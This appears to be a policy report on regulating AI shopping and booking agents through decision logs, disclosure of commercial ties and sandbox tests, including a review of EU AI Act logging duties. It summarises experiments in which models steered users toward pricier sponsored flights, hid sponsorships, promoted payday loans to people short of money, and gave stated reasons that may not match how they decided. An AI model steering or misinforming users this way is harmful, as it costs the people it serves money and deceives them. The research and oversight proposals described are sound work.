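# Decision logs, disclosure of commercial ties and sandbox testing as ways to regulate AI agents

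## How does an AI agent choose for its user, and what would the three rules do?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps on a person's behalf. Like a chatbot, it runs on a large language model, but it can also search websites, query databases, fill in forms and pay. People now use agents to compare products, order groceries and book hotels. The companies that offer these agents may earn money from the businesses the agents choose, through advertising, commissions or ownership. Three proposed rules address this conflict of interest. Agents would have to record the options they considered and why they rejected the ones they didn't choose, companies would have to disclose their commercial ties to sellers, and agents would have to be tested in sandboxes.

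AI agents range from those that pause for approval before each action to those that run a whole task unsupervised. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) treat how independently an agent acts as a design choice that has direct consequences for the user, depending on who makes it.

### Who stands behind an agent

The developer trains the language model. The deployer turns the model into a product and offers it to users. It also decides which websites and databases the agent can reach and which contracts to sign with sellers. "Provider" covers either company or both. A vendor is any business whose goods or services the agent may choose, such as a hotel, an airline or a shop. A commercial tie is any arrangement that gives the provider a financial interest in which vendor the agent chooses.

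One company often fills several of these roles. Google and OpenAI each develop and deploy their own models. A small travel company might instead rent a model from a developer and negotiate its own commissions with hotels. The developer may then know nothing about the commissions, and the travel company may know little about how the model was trained. Amazon sells goods itself, so its shopping agent can choose between Amazon and rival sellers. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the legal scholar Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, warns that a merchant's agent may have a built-in incentive to steer purchases toward the merchant's own products. Busch distinguishes between marketplace agents, operating system agents and independent agents because each type raises different concerns.

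### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for a well-rated hotel room under $200. The agent finds five hotels, A to E, and books Hotel C at $180. Hotel C pays the agent's provider a 15% commission, or $27. Hotel B costs $150, has the same rating and terms, and pays the provider nothing. The user has no reason to prefer C but pays $30 more for it.

The request leaves gaps. The user gave a maximum price but did not ask for the lowest one, and "well-rated" could mean four stars or a high guest score. The agent fills these gaps partly from stored information about the user, which can include an estimate of how much they are willing to pay, and partly from the system prompt. The deployer writes this set of standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words and the user normally does not see. A deployer that earns a percentage of the price has some reason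 to instruct the agent to treat $200 as a budget to spend.

The agent then searches for hotels using only the sources that the deployer has connected, which might include a booking platform's database, a hotel chain's own system or a general web search. Technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in 2024, specify how an agent connects to outside sources. As Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, these standards create no obligation of loyalty to the user. The deployer is free to connect only the platforms that pay it.

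Technical connections shape an agent's results even where no payment is involved. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reported that ChatGPT's shopping feature was taking more of its picks from sources with integrated product feeds, the structured lists of goods and prices that merchants supply. A shop without a feed may be picked less often simply because its data are harder to use. Vendors can also block agents. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it was banning agents from making reservations, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. A vendor's absence from an agent's results is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive.

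The candidate set consists of the options that reach the agent before it chooses, which in the example are five hotels. If a sixth hotel charges $140 but appears in none of the connected sources, the agent cannot book it, however carefully it compares the other five.

The order in which the candidates arrive can also matter, since an agent may read only the first page of results or give more weight to what it reads first. OpenAI's earlier checkout feature shows how a company's revenue can be tied to that order. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, it charged merchants a small fee on each purchase (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also listed the factors ChatGPT considered in ranking merchants that sold the same product. They included availability, price, quality and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled", as quoted in Mass Market Retailers. OpenAI's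 stated purpose was a better experience for the user, and many buyers may well prefer a faster checkout, but the last factor also favoured merchants whose sales earned OpenAI a fee. An outsider looking at the ranking could not have told whether that factor served convenience or revenue.

The model then compares the candidates on price, rating, location and cancellation terms. The system prompt can affect this comparison too. For example, it might say "where hotels are equally well rated, prefer our partners". A deployer could defend this mild instruction as a tie-breaker, but it would put Hotel C ahead of Hotel B regardless of price, because their ratings are equal.

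A preference can also come from training, when the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some outputs more likely. If the developer rewarded the model for completed bookings at partner hotels, the model might favour C without any written instruction that someone could find. A model could also develop a preference without any payment, for instance if its training text contained far more praise for a large chain than for a small independent hotel. In experiments, many models have favoured sponsored options over cheaper ones.

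The last steps are the choice and the payment. Some agents book at once and others ask first, but the approval screen may not help much. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how users of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool for agents, review the items, the total and the card before approving. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record would settle a dispute about whether the user agreed to Hotel C at $180, but it would not include Hotel B.

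The hotel then charges the user's card $180. The hotel and the provider settle the $27 under their own contract, and it doesn't have to appear on the user's receipt.

### Why the booking does not reveal its cause

The user receives a confirmation for a well-rated room at $180, which fits the request. The same confirmation could have several causes. The system prompt may have favoured partners, a paying platform may have placed Hotel C at the top of its list, or training may have tilted the model toward C's chain. The agent may also have made an honest mistake, such as comparing Hotel B's price with taxes to Hotel C's without.

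*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, asks whether an agent recommended a hotel chain because it suits the user best or because the company behind the agent gets a kickback. A person who searches a booking site can at least see other offers and notice a cheaper hotel, but someone who delegates the search may never see it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which a travel agent reserves a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed alternatives.

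They add that such steering usually costs each person little, which makes private lawsuits a poor remedy. In the hotel example, few people would sue over $30, even if they learned of it. Across 100,000 similar bookings, users would overpay by $3 million and the provider would collect $2.7 million.

### Which agents people use in late 2026, and how they earn money

The closest real counterpart to the example is hotel booking in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* describes how the user states the trip and preferences, receives a visual list of hotels with guest reviews, picks one, selects "Continue on Google" and pays through Google Pay. The feature began in August 2026, in the United States and in English. By November, Google appeared to be adding the same button to its ordinary hotel listings (Schwartz, 2026, *Google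 Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book*).

In this design the user still chooses from a visible list, so Hotel B would have a chance of being noticed, but the list is itself filtered. PhocusWire names ten partners for direct booking, including Expedia, Booking.com, Hilton and Marriott. It also quotes a Google manager, James Byers, who said that AI Mode also lists ways to book with companies outside the direct scheme. Relevant Audience's *Google starts rolling out hotel booking inside AI Mode* noted that the announcement did not explain how Google orders the hotels.

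*Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the hotel or booking platform, rather than Google, is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale, and handles customer service. Schneier on Security puts advertising at 80% to 90% of Google's revenue and notes that AI Mode increasingly carries ads. A Google agent could therefore have a stake in a hotel's success without a commission on any single room, because the hotel or the platform behind it may also be an advertiser.

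OpenAI has changed its arrangements more than once. In January 2026, InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) relayed a report that merchants using the Shopify sales platform would pay OpenAI 4% on purchases made through ChatGPT's checkout. By March, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), OpenAI had pulled back from that model and was concentrating on helping people find products. Walmart had found that the conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was a third of the rate when shoppers were sent to Walmart's own site. Axios concluded that, for now, AI was mostly shaping what people decided to buy and had less effect on where they paid.

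OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, including a consumer product called dots, complete purchases with a security check each time (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Only US subscribers to the Pro plan can use it at first. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and nearly 100 million users pay for it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI initially takes no share of these sales, so the 15% commission in the hotel example does not describe ChatGPT Wallet as it stands. The terms could change. Advertising could also influence the agents' choices, since OpenAI announced in January that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also expects users eventually to set spending limits or categories in advance and leave the purchase to the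 agent, which would remove the approval screen.

Amazon's position differs because it owns the store. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that can buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made the feature part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's shopping history and preferences. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in the app and potentially to steer them toward its advertising partners, but they do not measure whether it actually steers them. They also note that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, so a shopper who wants an agent to buy there has to use Amazon's.

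Fully delegated purchases are still a small part of this market, but consumers commonly use AI earlier in the process. In a National Retail Federation survey reported in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026), 49% of consumers planned to use AI to help with their holiday purchases. CERRE cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of e-commerce transactions by 2030.

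### What each rule would add

A decision log would record the options the agent considered, the one it chose and its reasons for rejecting the others. For the hotel booking, it would list five hotels with the prices the agent received and give a reason for rejecting Hotel B, though that reason might not be the true one.

Under a disclosure rule, the provider would have to reveal that Hotel C pays it a 15% commission and Hotel B pays nothing. This would give the user reason to suspect that the commission changed the booking, but would not prove it. Some scholars would go further and impose a duty of loyalty to the user.

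Sandbox testing examines how the agent behaves when conditions change. In a paired test, a tester could run the same request many times with Hotel C's commission and many times without it, keeping everything else fixed, and compare how often the agent picks C. A large gap would show that the commission affects the agent's choices in general, though no one could tell whether it decided a particular traveller's booking.

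The word "sandbox" has two meanings. Engineers use it for an isolated or simulated test environment in which they can watch a system and vary the conditions. The paired test above needs this kind of sandbox, with invented hotels and no real money. Lawyers and officials usually mean a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The agent might book real rooms for real travellers in such a scheme. A firm could complete it without anyone running a paired test, unless the regulator made one a condition of entry.

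## Do agents favour the companies that pay their providers?

A booking does not show why an agent chose it, so researchers run experiments in which they control which companies pay. In these experiments, most language models recommended a more expensive sponsored option when the system prompt instructed them to favour sponsors. There is much less evidence about the agents that companies offer to the public, and so far none of it shows an agent choosing a vendor because of a commission.

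### The flight-booking experiment

The most detailed test is in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two economy flights with similar schedules. An airline that sponsored the website offered one for $1,200 to $1,500, and a non-sponsor offered the other for $500 to $699.

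For each trial, the researchers drew three sponsors at random and named them in the system prompt, so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results. One version of the prompt read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". In another, the researchers asked the model to try to guide customers towards the sponsors, and in a third they told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference. None of the versions required the model to recommend a sponsor every time.

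Some customers were surgeons or executives, and others worked in a warehouse or a fast food restaurant. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type (richer or poorer) and reasoning mode (answering directly or reasoning first).

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Alibaba's Qwen-3 Next, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Two deployers could therefore give the same instruction to different models and get agents that behave very differently.

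Models recommended the sponsor to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. It tended to widen when models reasoned before answering, mainly because they then recommended the sponsor to richer customers more often.

In a follow-up, the prompt also stated the website's commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the customer had. Wu and colleagues then fitted a formula for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

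P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored option, c₀ the price of the other one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, and β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's extra cost and to the company's commission. In the hotel example, c₁ is $180, c₀ is $150 and rc₁ is the $27 commission.

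Most models had a moderate to high general leaning. They also responded to the customer's wealth, but much less consistently to the size of the commission. In a paired test, cutting Hotel C's commission from 15% to 5% might therefore change nothing, even if removing the instruction to favour partners would change a great deal.

### Other ways of favouring a sponsor

Wu and colleagues describe seven conflicts of interest, one of which is choosing the more expensive product. They tested the other six with customers who had already picked an airline, students with a maths problem and people short of money.

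| Conflict | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Two similar products, with the sponsored one dearer | 18 of 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| The user asks for a vendor that is not a sponsor | Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up a sponsored flight as well, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials |
| The model describes both products | Models stated no false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably at least 93% of the time |
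| The user might distrust a sponsored recommendation | On average, models that brought up a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | On average, models left out the price 21% of the time, and weaker models did so most |
| The model can do the task itself | Every model solved the maths problem, but Gemini 3 Pro also promoted a study service in 39% of responses |
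| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended payday loans more than 60% of the time |

A model that does well on one of these conflicts can do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended a payday loan and rarely praised the sponsored flight over the one the customer wanted. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

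### Were the models only following instructions?

In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel writer Gary Leff argues that the result amounts to "LLMs follow instructions", which is normally desirable. On this view, the experiment shows that a company can tell a model to favour sponsors, but not whether ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users towards sponsors today.

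Wu and colleagues reply that their prompts encouraged the models to favour sponsors but left the decision to the models, so the results reflect each model's default behaviour. The payday loan test supports this best, because its prompt asked the model to promote the lenders only "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". A model that suggests a high-cost loan to someone who has just gambled away their savings is hardly following that instruction, and Claude 4.5 Opus, given the same prompt, almost never suggested one.

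The results of another follow-up are also hard to explain as simple obedience. When the researchers added a line telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Leff is still right that the models did not seek out commissions unprompted. They were told who the sponsors were, and "try to guide customers towards purchasing" comes close to an order. But any deployer can add such a line to a system prompt. The experiment shows that steering would take little effort, but it does not show how many companies do it. Wu and colleagues want websites, as well as model developers, to be accountable for how their chatbots behave.

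Leff also objects that the cheapest flight is not always the best. On this route a more expensive airline can be worth the money, and a wealthy traveller might reasonably choose it. But the sponsor was drawn at random, so it was as likely to be the worse airline as the better one, and airline quality alone cannot explain a rate of 83%. A model could still have treated the high fare as a sign of quality, and some of the gap between richer and poorer customers may reflect sensible guesses about what they wanted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on price and that travellers care about other things too. Their main experiment also had no version without sponsors, so it did not measure how often each model picks the more expensive flight anyway.

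### Tests of newer models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, the rate rose by almost 80 percentage points when the customer's wealth was raised from $500 to $200,000, but changed by only a few points when the commission was raised from 1% to 20%.

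The tendency to favour sponsors is well supported, but its exact size is less certain. Maier and colleagues used other language models to classify the replies, and three of these models gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same set of replies.

They also found that customers had a simple defence. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. This probably works partly because the request states a preference that the original customers didn't state. The user in the hotel example could likewise ask for the cheapest well-rated room, and would then probably get Hotel B.

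*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) avoids both of Leff's objections. Nobody told the agents to favour a seller, and each task had exactly one product that met every requirement and was best on every preference the user had stated. The researchers built nine simulated marketplaces and ran each task in two versions with identical products and final prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, rankings that bury some products and charges that appear late.

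Across five model families, the agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On a subset of the tasks, sponsored placement alone reduced its rate from 100% to 63.3%. More reasoning helped on that subset. With all eight techniques switched on, the same model bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. But it failed in all 50 attempts when the shop had 2,112 products over 88 pages, because it always bought something from the first page. In the neutral version of that shop, it succeeded 90% of the time.

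In these tests the marketplace has the incentive, whereas in the hotel example the agent's provider does. The marketplace and the provider can be the same company, as at Amazon, and any provider that controls the order of the options could use the same technique. *PriceBench* (2026) reports that, in 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, five of 28 models tended to pick whichever hotel came first. Whoever controlled the order would control 88% to 100% of those models' bookings. A provider using such a model could favour Hotel C by listing it first, without putting anything suspicious in the system prompt.

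### Do people spend more when an assistant advises them?

These experiments measure what a model picks, but not what a person loses as a result. On the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment with real shoppers. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

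People who used an assistant spent more. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, yet the products had no better ratings on Amazon. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, however, and these shoppers still made the final choice themselves. Higher prices alone also do not show that an assistant was told to steer shoppers, because spending rose with the unmodified assistants too. Zac and Gal attribute that rise largely to the assistants' tendency to suggest established brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best sellers.

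*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports a much larger figure from Walmart, whose chief executive, John Furner, told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Owens and Law, who work for an advocacy group, treat this as a premium that the assistant extracts. But the figure is only a correlation, because shoppers were not randomly assigned to use Sparky, and people planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help. Sparky users may also have bought more items rather than more expensive ones.

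Steering people towards sponsored products does not always leave them measurably worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which a persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books, but did not significantly reduce the number who preferred the book to a dollar.

### What is known about agents on the market

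In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertising in the outside sources that agents consult. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that use the Model Context Protocol and found evidence of ads on 579 of them (0.57%). The true share could be higher, since many more servers require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored.

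The label matters because agents in earlier experiments tended to avoid products marked "Sponsored". Pouryousef and colleagues note that this effect weakens when the system prompt describes the agent as working for a booking platform. Their own study examined only what the servers sent, so it does not show whether agents passed the ads on to users or bought the advertised products. About half of the servers that returned ads included some inserted by the server's operator, who is not necessarily the agent's provider.

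Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a chatbot that the public uses. It found that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the text the model writes. This is reassuring about the ads themselves, but it cannot show whether ChatGPT also favours advertisers' products in its answers.

Providers do have a reason not to favour companies that pay them. View from the Wing quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. Altman thought a transaction fee acceptable if OpenAI took the same cut from every hotel. If that cut were a percentage rather than a flat fee, the provider would still have a small conflict of interest, because it would earn more from the dearer room. At 15% from both hotels, it would earn $27 from Hotel C and $22.50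 from Hotel B.

Fear of losing users' trust can discourage a provider from letting its agent favour companies that pay it, but only if users can find out. The provider can test for such favouritism by switching off a commission and seeing whether the agent's choice changes, but outsiders usually cannot.

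## What would a decision log record, and who requires one?

A decision log would give outsiders more to examine than the finished booking, but how much more depends on what it records. Most current logging rules and proposals cover what an agent does, and few clearly cover the options it rejected or why it rejected them.

### Actions, options and reasons

A decision log can have three layers. The action layer lists what the agent did, such as the searches it ran and the booking it made. The options layer lists what it could have chosen and the data it received about each option. The reasons layer gives the agent's explanation for each rejection.

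In the hotel example, an action log would contain a search and a $180 booking at Hotel C, but no mention of Hotel B. The options layer would add that Hotel B had the same rating and cost $150, and the reasons layer might add that Hotel B was "less convenient".

An agent's searches, results and payments pass as messages between it and outside services, so ordinary software can copy them automatically. But the agent's reasons don't exist in readable form until the language model writes them, so the log can only record the model's own account, which may not reflect how it actually made the decision.

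Options are easier to record when a booking platform returns a list than when an agent browses web pages as a person would. For the 88-page shop in Li and colleagues' tests, a logging rule would have to specify whether the agent had 2,112 options or only the two dozen on the first page. The smaller number is easier to verify because it covers only products whose data reached the model. If the log uses that number, it should also give the total, so that readers can see how much the agent left unread.

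### A log entry for the hotel booking

A full entry for the hotel booking might contain the following fields. The details that go beyond the original example are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 December 2026, 10:02 | Anyone checking the prices, which can change within hours |
| Version | Version numbers for the model, the agent software and the system prompt | The provider, to trace a change in behaviour; a regulator, to rerun the request |
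| Request | "A well-rated hotel room under $200", interpreted as a guest rating of at least 4.0 out of 5 and a total price including taxes | The user, who can correct the interpretation |
| Sources queried | One booking platform and one hotel chain, but no general web search | A competition authority, or a hotel that never appears in the results |
| Candidates | Hotels A to E, with prices, ratings and cancellation terms | The user, and Hotel B |
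| Ranking | C, A, B, E, D | A researcher comparing many entries |
| Choice | Hotel C at $180, approved by the user at 10:04 | The user, the hotel and the card company in a dispute |
| Stated reasons | One for each rejected hotel | The user, and an auditor checking them against the other fields |

The candidates, ranking and reasons would look like this, assuming that all five hotels offer free cancellation:

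| Hotel | Total price | Guest rating | Rank | Stated reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $195 | 4.6 | 2 | Costs more than C for only a slightly higher rating |
| B | $150 | 4.5 | 3 | Less convenient location |
| C | $180 | 4.5 | 1 | (chosen) |
| D | $120 | 3.7 | 5 | Rating below 4.0 |
| E | $215 | 4.4 | 4 | Over budget once taxes are added |

A reader can check the reasons for rejecting D and E against the numbers beside them. The reason for rejecting A is a matter of judgement, but it seems inconsistent with the choice of C. The agent would not pay $15 more for a slightly better rating, yet it paid $30 more than Hotel B's price for no better rating. Only the location could justify that, and the entry gives no addresses. If a rule required reasons without the facts behind them, a provider could fill this column with reasons that nobody can check.

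The entry also has no field for the $27 commission. Someone who knew which hotels pay the provider could learn a lot from the log, even without trusting the stated reasons. Suppose a regulator collected 10,000 entries in which two hotels had equal ratings and terms but different prices. The agent might pick the more expensive hotel 5% of the time when neither pays a commission, and 40% of the time when only the more expensive one does. That gap would be strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, because hotels that pay commissions may differ in ways the log leaves out, such as how reliably their booking systems work. A paired test would better separate the effect of commissions from the effect of such differences.

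The options layer also lets an auditor test a provider's promises. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has specified four things: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent finds the best value" specifies none of these. A testable version might be "In every hotel booking in December, our agent chose the cheapest of any candidates with equal ratings and terms." The entry above, once authenticated, would contradict that claim. If the log contained only actions, Zhao would call the verdict "undecidable", because nobody could tell whether a cheaper equivalent had been available.

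### Proposals for logging agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They defined an activity log as a record of certain inputs and outputs. Search results are inputs, so such a log could include all five hotels. They also mentioned logs of an agent's internal reasoning. They left the level of detail open, from brief summaries to a complete record for high-risk settings, and called for more research before anyone made logs compulsory.

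Chan and colleagues mentioned commercial bias only briefly in their paper. They warned that agents could subtly benefit their developers, as large platforms do when they favour their own products, and discussed this alongside other harms that may be delayed or visible only across many cases. The $30 overpayment is such a harm, so logs would have to be kept long enough, and someone would have to be able to combine enough of them, for a pattern to appear.

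Their paper also suggests a second source of evidence: logs kept by the outside services an agent uses. The company running an agent can see everything that goes in and out of it, while the operator of an outside service sees only that service's exchanges with the agent. A booking platform's log could confirm that it had sent the agent a price of $150 for Hotel B, but the platform would not know which other sources the agent had consulted.

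The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more specific about what a log should contain. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The report asks agent developers to log inputs, tool use, outputs and outcomes. It also asks for "reasoning traces", which include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, and for an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them.

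A rejected plan differs slightly from a rejected option. An agent that considers searching by neighbourhood but decides to search by price has rejected a plan, but no particular hotel. Hotel B fits more easily into the category of retrieved information that influenced the choice, since its price came from a search and should have affected the decision. Read generously, the companion report therefore covers all three layers, but a developer who read it narrowly could log an agent's plans in detail and never list the five hotels.

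Bengio and colleagues present the Consensus as a scientific document rather than a policy, and it binds nobody. The company practices they describe differ in scope. OpenAI has proposed a ledger of actions that users could audit without approving each step, but a ledger of actions alone would leave out Hotel B. Google's approach covers tool use, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would link every step, from planning to tool use, in a tamper-proof chain of evidence.

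Draft technical rules can be much narrower. Zhao examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, on authorising agents. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log limited to those fields might record that the agent booked a hotel, but not which one or at what price.

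### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains binding duties to keep logs and has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A travel company that offers a booking agent under its own brand would be a provider. A firm whose staff use that agent to arrange business trips would be a deployer, and a holidaymaker using it for a personal trip would be neither.

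The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, or helping deployers monitor it. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents.

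A six-month retention period for logs would often be too short for travel. If someone booked Hotel C in January for a stay in August, the provider could delete the log before the traveller arrived.

Article 12 specifies minimum contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record the period of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the results. Even this list, the most detailed part of Article 12, does not include input data that led to no match.

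For other high-risk systems, what the log must contain depends on its purposes, which can require recording rejected options. For example, the provider of an agent that ranks job applicants could hardly detect discrimination without knowing whom the agent rejected as well as whom it recommended. But Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Providers therefore have considerable freedom in deciding what to log.

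None of the three articles gives users or rejected vendors access to the logs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, so it would not cover a hotel booking.

Most agents that shop for consumers will probably fall outside the Act's logging duties, which apply to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover, or because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice.

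*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied the EU's AI Act to nine common categories of agent. It found that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, not on its internal design. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions and processes refunds generally is not, unless it forms part of decisions about credit or insurance. By the same reasoning, the Act would require logs from the hiring agent but not from one that chooses between hotels.

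Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products, such as medical devices, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

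A provider can also argue that a system in one of the Annex III areas is exempt from the high-risk duties because it poses no significant risk. The European Union simplified registration for such systems in the same regulation. The provider must still document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

### The draft standards

Article 12 leaves the technical details to standards, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard specifically for the AI Act ("prEN" marks a draft). Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, describes them as two layers, with the international standards body ISO supplying the technical specification and CEN, its European counterpart, connecting it to European regulation.

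ISO/IEC 24970 has reached the final draft stage, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European version is due to be published on 14 June 2027, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The separate European draft is at an earlier stage. National standards bodies could comment on it from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the first logging duties begin.

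Both standards tie logging to risk. ISO/IEC 24970 is for use with a risk management system, and the German engineering association VDE lists "risk management activities to identify the appropriate events" among the requirements of the European draft. A provider therefore works out what could go wrong, then decides which events to log. If it does not regard commercial steering as a risk, it has little reason to record the hotels its agent rejected.

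Two definitions in the European draft make that outcome more likely. Harm means damage to someone's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and a $30 overpayment may well be neither. Traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or provider can use the logs to verify that the system worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If the provider had designed its agent to prefer partner hotels, the booking of Hotel C could pass that check.

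The table compares how far the main proposals and rules extend.

| Source | Legal force in December 2026 | Actions | Rejected options | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | None, a research proposal | Yes | Possibly, as inputs | Possibly, as logs of internal reasoning |
| Bengio and colleagues | None, voluntary guidance | Yes | Probably, as retrieved information or rejected plans | Yes, as reasoning traces |
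| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Where relevant to risk or monitoring | Not named, but sometimes needed to detect a risk | Not named |
| Draft standards from ISO/IEC and CEN | None yet | Where the provider's risk analysis calls for it | Same condition | Same condition |

### Rules for people who reject options

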